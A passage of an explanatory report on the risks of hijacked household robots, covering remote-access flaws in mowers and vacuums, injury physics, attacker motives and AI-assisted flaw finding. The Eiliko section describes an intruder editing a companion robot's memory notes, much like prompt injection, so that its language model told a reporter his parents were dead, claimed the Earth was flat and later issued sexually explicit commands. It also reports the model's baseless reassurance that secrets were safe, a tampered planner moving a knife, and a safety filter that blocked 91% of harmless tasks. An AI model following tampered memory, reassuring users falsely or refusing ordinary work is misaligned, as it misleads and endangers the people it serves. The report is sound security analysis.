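Yarbo at first defended the remote access. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that the company told Makris it had deliberately designed the access so staff could deal with mechanical and software problems. Remote repair helps owners of a machine too heavy to post back to the factory, but it doesn't require a permanent connection or a shared password. The owner could open a session when something breaks, and each robot could have its own password.

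*Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (Hollister, 2026) reports that Yarbo made a detailed pledge to fix the flaws after the story appeared. Clubic still described the access as permanent on 3 July, but it was relying on Makris's analysis from May, so its article doesn't show whether Yarbo had fixed the flaws by then. Owners could do little in the meantime. Gadget Review says software updates restored the default password, which would have undone any new password an owner had set.

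A shared password is less dangerous when attackers can't connect from outside the home. Modux, a security laboratory working with the British consumer group Which?, found a shared password on the Enabot Ebo Air, a small wheeled robot with a camera for entertaining families and pets. According to Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*, an intruder who had first got onto the home's Wi-Fi could have moved the robot, watched through its camera and talked to the people at home. Modux thought that control from anywhere was possible but did not achieve it. Enabot removed the remote login service, which nobody was using. It also fixed the factory reset, which had left the Wi-Fi password on the robot, where a second-hand buyer could have found it.

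### How a stranger changed what Eiliko said

Eiliko, made by Energize Lab, is a talking companion about the size of a keychain, according to Creative Bloq's *Forget Labubus…I just discovered the Eiliko and I NEED one*. It clips to a bag or sits on a desk and responds to touch and voice, as Notebookcheck's *Eiliko* describes. A large language model generates its replies. In October 2026, The Verge reported that Azdoufal, who had found the DJI flaw, could read conversations with the robot and change its behaviour.

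TechSpot's summary of the investigation, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), reports that Azdoufal had access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, or about 190 per robot. The service had also analysed what people said to build profiles of them, which included names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 of the profiles were of children. The largest share of the data came from the United States.

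When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", it returned passages in which users had asked about death. One profile recorded that a woman felt isolated and found it hard to trust her family, which a swindler could exploit. Photographs of children and short sound recordings, one with a baby crying in the background, were at publicly accessible web addresses. Eiliko has a larger version with a camera, and some of the images on the service were not encrypted.

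The Verge tested the access on its own reporter, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister. He bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. This is stronger evidence than the 13 million figure because it shows he could follow a chosen person's conversations almost as they happened.

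During that conversation, Hollister asked whether the robot shared what it heard, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." The model had no information about how Energize Lab stored its data. It produced a reassuring answer because that fitted the question, so a user can't learn anything about a robot's security by asking it.

Azdoufal then changed the robot's memory. A language model doesn't retain earlier conversations by itself, so software stores notes about the user and adds them to the model's input before it replies. Bondu's toy used records of past conversations in the same way. Someone who can edit those notes can change what the model treats as true about the user.

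The effect is much like that of a prompt injection, but the false text comes from the maker's own records, so nothing about its source marks it as suspect. The attacker doesn't have to hide an instruction in a calendar invitation or on a wall and hope that the model follows it. A better-trained model might reject an absurd claim, but it couldn't detect that someone had changed the owner's name.

After the change, the robot called Hollister Martha, told him that a car crash had killed his parents, and said that the Earth was flat. When he objected that a teacher had taught him otherwise, it replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself. Hollister was an adult running a test, but a six-year-old who hears from a favourite toy that their parents are dead may believe it. An intruder could also use the toy's profile of the child to choose the lie that would hurt most.

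Two safeguards worked during this exchange. The robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic, which avoided a false claim but also withheld the correct answer. The safeguards failed on the family's supposed death and the shape of the Earth. The most serious failure came in a later test, when Azdoufal asked Hollister to reconnect the robot to the internet and the robot began giving sexually explicit, coercive commands.

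The answer about the stranger's car doesn't show that Eiliko's protections against abduction are sound. TechSpot doesn't say whether Azdoufal had tried to change that answer, so the safeguard may not have been tested. The sexual commands are more informative, since almost any maker of a children's companion would try to block them.

These changes affected one robot, whose user had agreed to the test. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. He didn't demonstrate this, but it is plausible because he could already reach every robot's records through the same service. Hollister's Eiliko had to be reconnected, which suggests that its owner's one defence was to keep it off the internet, though it would presumably lose much of its ability to converse.

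Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings, TechSpot reported on 17 October, so owners had no statement from the company about what it had fixed. Shops have reacted more visibly to AI toys in general. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon removed some children's chatbot toys in early December after a campaign by the advocacy group Fairplay and others. Eiliko is not among the eight brands that Fairplay listed as removed, and companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. Removing a product from sale also doesn't make the robots people already own any safer.

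### Fleet access, a language model and a body that can injure

The most alarming kind of remote hijacking would combine access to a whole fleet, a language model that controls the robots' actions, and robots strong enough to hurt someone. None of the five cases has all three.

| Robots | Access to the fleet from anywhere | Language model | Body able to injure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI and Shark vacuums | Yes | None reported | Barely |
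| Yarbo mowers | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Eiliko companions | Yes, for data; claimed for changes to speech | Yes, for conversation | No |
| Unitree humanoids | Claimed, without details of tests | Yes | Yes |

Unitree's humanoids come closest. If the GEEKCon team's claim about Unitree's cloud is true, the humanoids had all three elements, although few of them are in homes.

The Yarbo case suggests that the language model is the least necessary of the three, since Makris could drive a mower onto a person without one. A model might add scale, because a person steering by hand has to watch each robot's surroundings and can probably drive only one or two at a time. Eiliko needed no steering. After Azdoufal changed its memory, the model generated its own replies to whatever Hollister said. Those replies could only be words, because Energize Lab had given the model no movement that could hurt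 anyone.

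## What harm a hijacked robot could do in a home

The third premise is that a household robot can do serious harm. This is true of humanoids. In November 2025, one kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four teeth, although the cause was an operator's mistake and not an attack. A robot vacuum can do little worse physically than trip someone, but hijackers can still use one to distress people, as strangers did in 2024 through the loudspeakers of Ecovacs vacuums they had taken over.

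### How hard a robot can hit

Kinetic energy gives a first estimate of the force of a collision:

E = ½ m v²

A moving robot's kinetic energy in joules is half its mass in kilograms times the square of its speed in metres per second. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s carries about 0.2 joules, roughly the energy of a small apple that has fallen 20 cm. A 30 kg humanoid moving at 1 m/s carries 15 joules, about as much as a large bag of flour that has fallen a metre.

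The speeds in the table are for comparison and are not top speeds.

| Robot | Mass | Energy | Reach and grip | Main physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | About 4 kg | 0.2 J at 0.3 m/s | Floor only, no arm | Tripping someone |
| Yarbo mower | 91 kg | 11 J at 0.5 m/s | Ground only, with blades | Weight and cutting |
| Small robot dog | About 15 kg | 7.5 J at 1 m/s | Near the floor, usually no arm | Tripping or knocking someone over |
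| Unitree G1 humanoid | 35 kg | 17.5 J at 1 m/s | Each arm holds 2 to 3 kg | Kicks and falls |
| Neo humanoid | 30 kg | 15 J at 1 m/s | Adult height, lifts 70 kg | Falls and held objects |

Doubling a part's speed quadruples its kinetic energy, so a robot's fastest parts matter a great deal. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a top running speed of 6.2 m/s and a hand speed of 8 m/s. Neo would carry about 29 joules at a walk and 577 at a full run, though few living rooms have space for it to run that fast. Swinging an arm takes much less room, and if one kilogram of hand and forearm moved at 8 m/s, it would carry 32 joules, more than the whole robot does at a walk.

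The formula leaves out the danger from a mower's blades, whose speed doesn't depend on how fast the machine drives. Most robot mowers are much lighter than Yarbo's, but they also cut grass with spinning blades.

A robot dog can also be dangerous because it doesn't detect everything around it. Posch reports that the distance sensor on Benn Jordan's Unitree dog sits below the head, where it can't detect most of what is behind and around the robot. Jordan had wanted the dog to guard his chickens but gave up the idea because the dog might have trampled them.

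Unitree asks buyers of the G1 to keep a "sufficient safe distance" between the robot and people. That advice is sensible for a laboratory, but a family sharing a kitchen with the robot can't follow it.

### The limits that engineers use

When factory robots work beside people without a fence, engineers limit the force and pressure of any contact. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives limits for 29 points on the body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted these limits in ISO/TS 15066, its specification for such robots.

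| Part of the body | Force while clamped | Force in a brief impact | Pressure while clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No extra allowance | 110 to 130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | No extra allowance | 110 N/cm² |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 140 to 210 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² |
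| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210 to 220 N/cm² |

These limits are cautious. The force limits are below the level that causes even minor injury. Each pressure limit is the point at which three-quarters of 100 test subjects had begun to feel pain. A robot that exceeds a limit will probably cause pain, but not necessarily serious injury.

The energy of a collision can be turned into a force by treating the body as a spring. The robot stops once all its energy has gone into compressing the spring, so ½mv² = F²/(2K), which gives:

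F = v √(mK)

K is the stiffness of the part of the body the robot hits. When DGUV tests robots, it uses 60 N/mm for the lower leg and 25 N/mm for the chest. With these values, the 4 kg vacuum would hit a shin with about 147 N, well below the 260 N limit. The 30 kg humanoid moving at 1 m/s would hit a chest with about 866 N, three times the limit for the chest, and would reach that limit at 0.32 m/s.

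This is a worst case, because it assumes a hard robot with its whole mass behind the blow and a person who can't move back. Neo's soft covering would lower the force. 1X also lists a head injury criterion below 250. This crash-test measure depends on how sharply an impact accelerates the head and for how long, and US rules for cars allow up to 700 for an adult dummy. The product page doesn't specify the impact, so the figure may not apply to a running robot or a fall.

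No equivalent limits exist for homes. DGUV excludes household robots from its guidance and tells engineers to keep robots away from people's heads, which they can do at a fixed workstation but not where a toddler is playing on the floor. The force values are also less certain than the table suggests. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) calls the existing limits "preliminary" because they came from a literature survey and nobody had checked them in experiments on people. Newer measurements come from working-age adults, so limits based on them may not protect a child or a frail 85-year-old.

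The 2014 standard for robots that help people at home, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, sets no limits on impacts. It notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed when it appeared. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics* standard for service robots, had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. The proposed update still sets no limits and proposes no test methods, which the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Another unpublished draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), would limit the energy of contacts as well as their force and pressure, but only for the body up to the shoulders.

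### Falls, pinches and held objects

A humanoid can do more damage by falling on someone than by walking into them. A fall releases about mgh of energy, where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.8 m/s² and h is the height of its centre of mass. If Neo's centre of mass is halfway up its body, that is about 250 joules, more than 16 times the energy in the walking example. The floor would absorb some of it, but a person underneath could absorb a large share.

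Neo is also light for its kind. The average humanoid weighs 66 kg and stands 163 cm tall, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE. Prather and Keller warn that a robot that loses its balance could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. Even Neo would press on someone with up to 294 N if it lay across their chest, twice the limit for clamping. An emergency stop may not help, because a robot that balances actively can topple when it loses power. ISO acknowledges this problem in its *Robotics* draft for self-balancing industrial machines, which excludes household robots.

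A robot can also hurt someone while getting up from a fall. In February 2026, a G1 that was trying to stand kicked a man in the nose and caused heavy bleeding, according to Futurism. Eren Chen, who shared a video showing the kick, blamed training that makes the robot do whatever it takes to stand up. Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, a competing robot maker.

A robot can pinch someone with little kinetic energy, because its motor keeps pushing after the robot has stopped. The person may also be unable to pull away, which is why most limits for clamping are half those for a brief impact. The G1's strongest motor produces 90 newton-metres of torque at the knee, and its leg is 0.6 m long. If the lower leg is half that length, the knee alone could push the foot against something with about 300 N. 1X describes Neo's covered joints as pinch-proof. Neo is also one of only two humanoids that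 Prather and Keller found without a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

A held object can make a gentle movement dangerous because pressure is force divided by area. A push of 20 N is well below every force limit in the table. It produces 20 N/cm² through a fingertip that covers 1 cm², but 2,000 N/cm² through a knife edge that touches 0.01 cm² of skin, which is ten times the limit for the back of the hand. Roberta Nelson Shea, a safety expert at Universal Robots, asked in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a weak, force-limited robot is still acceptable if it handles a knife. The same question applies to a home robot that loads the dishwasher. The toy-hand test with a tampered planner showed that a robot arm can carry out the harmful movement, but it did not show how badly the movement would have hurt a person.

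### Injuries from robots that nobody hijacked

Accidents are the best evidence of what these machines do to real people. A five-year-old girl lost four teeth when a robot kicked her in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, which she was visiting with her kindergarten. In 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部* (2026), her mother says the security video shows the robot taking two steps forward, raising its leg and spinning while the girl stood still. One tooth came out at once, a loose one soon followed, and two more fell out during treatment because the kick had damaged her gums. Doctors stitched her lip, and she has had five laser treatments for the scar.

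The museum says the operator misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙* (2026) reports that the company running the show confirmed Unitree had made the robot. The operator used the robot's ordinary controls, so an intruder with the same controls could presumably have caused the same injury. The case supports the third premise even though no one hijacked the robot.

Other accidents at public shows were less serious. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised, 中国新闻周刊 reports. A month later, a dancing robot's arm hit a child in the face in a shopping centre in Shaanxi, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). On 1 June, a humanoid, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the stomach in Urumqi,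 according to the AI Incident Database. He fell in pain but was not seriously injured, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

Robots also hit experienced staff. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a G1 copying a person's movements kicked an engineer in December 2025. In a near miss ten months earlier, a larger Unitree humanoid, the H1, lurched at a festival visitor in Tianjin who had held out a hand to shake. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) calls this an attack but attributes it to a programming or sensor error.

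These cases can't be used to estimate how often humanoids injure people, because news outlets report filmed kicks but not safe performances. They also happened at shows and tests rather than in homes. A home robot has fewer people around it and less need for martial arts moves, but it works without a trained operator or a barrier.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American maker Figure AI, sued the company for wrongful dismissal on 21 November 2025. He alleges that he warned executives that its humanoid robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). According to the complaint, impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than double the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

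The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and gashed a steel refrigerator door. Futurism reports that the gash was a quarter of an inch deep. Robotics and Automation News gives three-quarters of an inch but credits Futurism, so the larger figure may be a copying error. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. Gruendel's account is an allegation, and he has a stake in the case. The impact tests, if they exist and were published, would be better evidence than either side's statements.

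### Harm without contact

Researchers listed the harms of hijacked household robots long before language models controlled any. Denning, Matuszek and colleagues tested three robots then on sale for *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009). The Rovio was a camera on wheels for adults, the Spykee was a similar toy for children, and the RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid that could grip things.

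Spying was the easiest harm to demonstrate. The team intercepted a Rovio's traffic and rebuilt the video from it. A robot's camera is more intrusive than a fixed one because the intruder can choose the view. The Spykee was designed for children to manage themselves, perhaps in a bedroom. A stranger could also collect floor plans from the DJI vacuums.

The team also considered whether robots could help a burglar. In the laboratory, they used two robots together to photograph a set of keys clearly enough for someone to copy them, though they didn't make a copy. Neither robot could have done this alone, so a maker who checks only its own product might miss the risk. The RoboSapien could grip a door knob but was too weak to open the door. Newer robots may be able to, since 1X's page for Neo gives "Get the door" as an example command.

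People may also help a hijacked robot. *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Two Artificially…* cites an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which many students were willing to let an unknown robot into their dormitory. The experiment did not test whether people would trust a hijacked robot that was already inside.

Denning and colleagues argued that the other harms on their list were possible but didn't demonstrate them. A robot could break valuables, push something fragile down the stairs or knock a bowl of grapes onto the floor, where a toddler might choke on them. A more capable machine could start a fire, or fail to give someone medicine or help them move. The 2009 robots were too weak for most of this, and the toy humanoid couldn't light a match.

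The table orders the harms by the strength of the evidence, not by how serious they are.

| Harm | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shouting abuse at residents | Happened through hijacking | Ecovacs vacuums |
| Injuring someone with a kick or a collision | Happened by accident; demonstrated by hijackers on a mannequin | Accidents at shows; GEEKCon |
| Watching and mapping a home | Demonstrated | DJI vacuums; Denning and colleagues |
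| Driving a heavy machine onto a person | Demonstrated on a willing reporter | Yarbo mower |
| Manipulating someone through a companion robot | Demonstrated on an adult | Eiliko |
| Cutting someone with a held knife | Demonstrated on a toy hand | Tampered robot planner |
| Copying house keys | Demonstrated up to the photograph | Denning and colleagues |
| Tripping or confusing a frail person | Argued | Denning and colleagues |
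| Breaking things, starting a fire or opening a door to a burglar | Argued | Denning and colleagues |
| Withholding medicine or care | Argued | Denning and colleagues |

Harassment through a robot's loudspeaker was only hypothetical in 2009, but by 2024 strangers had done it. The harms that are still hypothetical therefore deserve attention, though they are not all equally close to happening. Shouting at someone requires only a robot with a loudspeaker, whereas withholding care requires a robot that someone already depends on, and such robots are still rare in homes.

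### Who is most exposed

Small children are at risk from both a robot's movements and its speech. A kick that would bruise an adult's thigh can hit a child's face, where the force limit is less than a third of the limit for the thigh. Denning and colleagues also argued that an attacker could exploit a child's emotional bond with a robot, and the Eiliko test makes this more plausible. *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces* (Yap, 2026) reports similar warnings about misinformation and attachment for children and older people. These are experts' concerns and not evidence of harm.

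Even a light robot can be dangerous to a frail person. Denning and colleagues suggest that an intruder could use a Rovio to trip an unsteady person, especially if poor hearing kept them from noticing it. Most of the energy in a fall comes from the person's own weight, so a vacuum's 0.2 joules is a poor measure of the danger. Strange noises or speech from the robot might also confuse a person with dementia. Prather and Keller rank support for elderly and disabled people among the most dangerous uses of humanoids, since the robot has to touch the person to do its job.

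Victims of domestic abuse face a different risk, because a former partner with the app password may also know the layout of the home, when the victim is alone and what frightens them. Denning and colleagues include strangers, neighbours, thieves and "the mean kid down the block" among the attackers they describe, but not partners. With Neo, the password might also let a former partner move the robot, because 1X advertises that owners can pilot it from anywhere in the world with an app and a headset. This risk is an inference from how accounts work, and none of the injuries or takeovers described above involved a former partner.

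## Who would do it, and how likely it is

The fourth premise is that someone would choose to hijack a household robot and harm the people who live with it. This has happened, but rarely. In the known malicious cases, the hijackers shouted or spied, and researchers carried out nearly all the other takeovers as tests. AI is making it much quicker to find security flaws, but a flaw doesn't show that anyone wants to use it.

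### Harassers, partners, extortionists and states

On 8 December 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, published a study of how robots and drones could change crime and policing (Riehle, *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, 2026). The study lists criminal networks and hostile actors among those who might misuse the machines. According to van der Hoeven's *Europol Warns*, the study offers plausible scenarios, not predictions.

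The table separates what malicious people have done from what researchers have demonstrated.

| Attacker | Motive | Access needed | Malicious case | Researchers' demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster or harasser | A reaction | A stolen login or a flaw in the maker's servers | Abuse shouted through Ecovacs vacuums | A vacuum that told its owner, by name, that it was watching |
| Current or former partner | Jealousy or control | A shared password | A husband filmed his wife through a vacuum | None needed |
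| Extortionist | Money | Software on the robot, or private recordings | None known | Ransomware on two kinds of robot |
| State | Intelligence | The maker's servers or updates | None known | Remote access to Unitree's Go1 robot dogs |

The people who shouted through the Ecovacs vacuums seem to have wanted only a reaction. Harassers like these don't need a particular victim, so a flaw that exposes thousands of homes suits them well. Most would probably not try to injure anyone. But a stranger who makes a humanoid robot dance in a room they can barely see could accidentally hurt a child, as an operator did at the museum in Xiangyang.

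Partners have a stronger motive and the easiest access. In December 2023, a man who suspected his wife of an affair remotely activated the robot vacuum in their home. He reportedly meant to turn on the sound but started the live camera instead, and he recorded her with her lover. He later received a five-month jail sentence for the secret filming, according to The Nightly's *Husband uses robot vacuum to catch wife cheating then goes to jail*. The effect on his wife was the same as if the vacuum had been hijacked, but the case is closer to misuse because he lived there too and didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

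A partner who has moved out can still use other connected devices to harass someone at home. In May 2018, a court convicted an estranged husband of stalking and harassment after he used the home's control system remotely. He said he had only switched lights and adjusted the television's volume. An appeal overturned the stalking conviction but not the harassment conviction, Vice reports, and he received a three-year ban on contacting his wife. A robot that can follow someone from room to room would be a much more powerful tool for harassment than lights and a television.

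The evidence on extortion comes from a 2018 demonstration in which researchers at the security firm IOActive infected NAO and Pepper, two humanoid robots from SoftBank, with software that disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes this as proof that criminals could make money from a robot's downtime. The argument is convincing for a factory, which loses income while its robots are idle, but a family can do the chores itself. Private recordings would give a criminal more leverage over a family. Martim Brandão, a robotics lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge that surveillance and blackmail through hacked care or household robots were plausible. Criminals may also prefer to extort a robot's manufacturer, which has more money than its customers and far more to lose if its whole fleet stops.

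A state has the resources for a difficult attack but usually little interest in ordinary households. The more likely targets at home are officials, dissidents and people with access to industrial secrets. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes a fictional case of industrial spying in which a munitions maker buys 100 humanoid robots and finds that they send sound, video and maps of the factory to another country.

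The report also overstates its evidence in a caption, which states that researchers found Unitree's G1 quietly sending audio and video. The Alias Robotics team whose work the report relies on could not confirm this, and the main text describes the transmission of audio and video only as potential.

### What a count of flaws can show

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, produced the December 2026 database of robot flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit the flaws in 897 of the database's 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 records specific to robots (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.

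The 79.1%, like the 65.5% from the same database, is a share of recorded flaws, not of household robots, and each flaw counts once regardless of how many units the product sold. "Nearby" includes Bluetooth range. The group also judged that 81 of the recorded robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own analysis and that the attacks are unproven.

The figure for fixes probably understates how many flaws makers have repaired, because makers do not disclose every repair. Unitree, for example, cancelled the Go1's remote-access key without announcing it. However, a published fix protects only the owners who install it.

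Counts can also miss flaws. In 2026, Alias Robotics and its partners found 38 flaws in consumer robots but did not request entries in the main public register, because they think it does little to get products repaired.

The database also has a commercial connection, because VicOne, the security firm behind the leaflet demonstration, helped to build it. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community a "vendor-neutral program" that the company supports, but CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* describes the group's Robotic Hacking Village as the work of researchers behind VicOne's own laboratory. This connection is a reason to have someone else check the judgements about safety, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

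Even a perfect count would cover only part of the risk. For one home in one year, the risk is roughly:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(takeover, given an attempt) × P(harm, given a takeover)

Security flaws mainly affect the chance that an attempted hijacking succeeds. If one home in 100,000 faced an attempt each year, no more than one in 100,000 would have its robot hijacked that year, even if every attempt succeeded. But a well-known flaw that is easy to exploit can also lead to more attempts, because it tempts people who would not otherwise have tried.

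There is little evidence about attempts to hijack robots, and most of it concerns robots outside the home. Many laboratories and companies build robots with the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is free software. Radical Notion's *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities* lists 33 flaws in ROS published since 2020. Working attacks are public for 22 of these, but none is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue can include only flaws whose use someone noticed and reported, and few families would recognise an attack on their robot.

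Chen, Der and colleagues repeatedly searched the internet for exposed robots that run ROS and found more than 190 on average. They also set up decoys, which recorded other people searching for such robots. Someone who searches for a robot may not attack it, and some of these people may have been researchers too. The total is also tiny compared with the number of household robots, most of which connect through their makers' servers.

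Some warnings imply more attacks than they report. The security firm Rescana put "active exploitation" in the title of an alert about the G1 flaws that Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August 2026. The alert reports only demonstrations by independent researchers and no criminal or state use.

### The same mistakes nine years apart

IOActive has reviewed the security of robots twice, in 2017 and, with Alias Robotics, in 2026.

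| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | More than a dozen, from makers such as SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots | A lawn mower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk |
| Flaws | Nearly 50 | 38, of which 30 were critical or high in severity |
| Average per robot | Fewer than 4 | About 13 |
| Makers' response | Four of six replied; two promised repairs they never made | The exoskeleton's maker refused to take reports |

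The higher average doesn't prove that robots have become less secure, because the two reviews tested different kinds of product and the later team used an AI program to search for flaws. The kinds of flaw they found are better evidence. In 2017, IOActive found robots that accepted connections without a login, sent data unencrypted and installed updates without checking who had made them. It recommended fixes for all of these, but none of the three robots tested in 2026 had those fixes.

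The 2026 review doesn't independently confirm Alias Robotics' findings, because its author helped write the study that produced them. It also ends by offering IOActive's services to companies that use robots. The pattern does match the shared password at Yarbo and the missing ownership checks at DJI and Unitree. However, Makris and Laflamme, who found the Yarbo and Unitree flaws, have also written papers with Alias Robotics, so the DJI case is the most independent support.

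### How AI changes the skill required

Sammy Azdoufal was using an AI coding assistant when he accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums. Because he is a software engineer, his case is better evidence that AI saves experts time than that it lets beginners hack large numbers of robots.

In a March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how much AI could do with less help. They gave Alias Robotics' hacking program the names of the three robots in the table but no technical documents. The program looked for ways in and tested them, while a person guided the work and intervened if a test reached the maker's servers. It helped find the 38 flaws in about seven hours. One set of flaws would have let an intruder send commands to all 267 mowers then connected to the maker's service.

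The team estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours, nearly five times as long. Neither figure comes from a controlled measurement. A separate human team did test the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the study's claim that such flaws previously took "months" to find. The results support the more modest conclusion that AI makes a skilled tester several times faster and may let someone who knows little about robots do much of the same work.

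AI can also help attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack faster. In research cited by the study, language models reproduced attacks on known flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. At that price, an attacker needs little commitment, and a flaw that stays unpatched for months after publication is more dangerous than it used to be.

Criminals already target the software around AI agents. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, the security company ESET reports scanning nearly 800,000 add-on "skills", which tell an agent how to perform tasks and use tools. Since March 2026, it has blocked more than 3,000 as malicious, or about 0.4%, and flagged another 25,000 as suspicious. These skills were for AI agents in general, but a robot whose owner could install such skills might be exposed to the same kind of attack.

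The same tools help defenders. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published tests in which its Claude models searched software for mistakes that don't cause a crash and so are hard to detect automatically. Given only the code, Claude found 11 of 21 previously known bugs, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. It also found new bugs, including flaws in macOS and in a design for a security chip, which have since been fixed. It found more than a hundred others in one part of the Linux kernel, and the kernel's maintainers are fixing them. The tests didn't involve robots, but many robots run on Linux, including the mower that Alias Robotics tested.

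A maker has one clear advantage over an outsider, since it can run these tools on its complete code before it sells any robots. After that, its position is weaker, because it has to repair every serious flaw and get the repairs to every owner, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. AI also can't help a company that ignores reports of flaws, and Hypershell, the exoskeleton's maker, told the researchers it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

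Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose that robots carry defensive AI agents to detect attacks and repair flaws automatically, but they did not test the idea. An agent that can rewrite a robot's software would also be a valuable target for intruders.

### Why bother with a robot?

Very few homes contain a robot strong enough to injure someone, and this may not change soon. Robotics experts who spoke to The Verge doubted that robots would spread as quickly as Europol's researchers imagine. Someone who wants to hurt a particular person has simpler methods, which don't require the victim to own a suitable robot or the robot to stay upright, and a burglar can break a window. Above all, hardly anyone has carried out a malicious attack, although tens of millions of connected robots are in use and many have had serious flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the practical risk to most British households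 today as small.

Unlike someone with a brick, an attacker who hijacks a robot can be in another country, beyond the reach of the local police. An injury may also look like the result of a malfunction, especially since humanoids already kick people by accident. The maker's servers may record who logged in and when, which would make an attack harder to deny, but an intruder with root access might be able to erase the records on the robot itself.

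Scale is the strongest part of the reply. Juraj Janosik, head of AI at ESET, argues in Computer Weekly that attackers gain far more from stolen credentials, cloud services and update systems than from a single robot, because these may let them influence many devices at once. ESET sells security software, but the fleet cases support him. An attacker with access to 11,000 mowers doesn't need to know where any particular person is standing. If one mower in a hundred had someone within reach, 110 people would be at risk. The attacker wouldn't need to be targeting any of them in particular, so the argument that there are easier ways to hurt a chosen victim doesn't apply.

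The reply is convincing for spying and harassment, which need only the robots people already own, and fairly convincing for the extortion of makers. It is much weaker for a planned assault on one person by a humanoid robot, because the attacker would need a victim who owns one. Much of the sceptical case does not apply to former partners. They have already chosen their victim, may have the password, and may be unable to use simpler methods because they live too far away or are under a court order.

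Recorded Future considers it "almost certain" that a major incident involving AI-controlled machines will occur within ten years, and it treats the abuse through Ecovacs vacuums as an early sign. The forecast is less alarming for households than it sounds, because a long shutdown at an automated factory or the theft of industrial secrets would fulfil it as well as an injury by a hijacked robot. The company doesn't explain why it is so confident, and it recommends its own products among the remedies.

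Criminals have had years to exploit robot vacuums, so the lack of past attacks on them is reassuring. The lack of attacks on humanoids is much less informative, because almost no homes have had one.

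## Software filters that check a robot's actions

The fifth premise is that safeguards would not stop a hijacked robot from doing harm. One possible safeguard is an action-level safety filter, which checks what the robot is about to do. Such filters stopped nearly every attack in some of their designers' own tests. In an independent comparison from October 2026, however, the filter that prevented the most harm also blocked 91% of harmless household tasks.

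Plan filters check the consequences of a language model's proposed steps in the current scene, for example whether going to the bedroom would leave a stove unattended. Motion filters check the physics of a movement, whatever its purpose, such as how fast the robot is approaching a person.

### From a general rule to a checked plan

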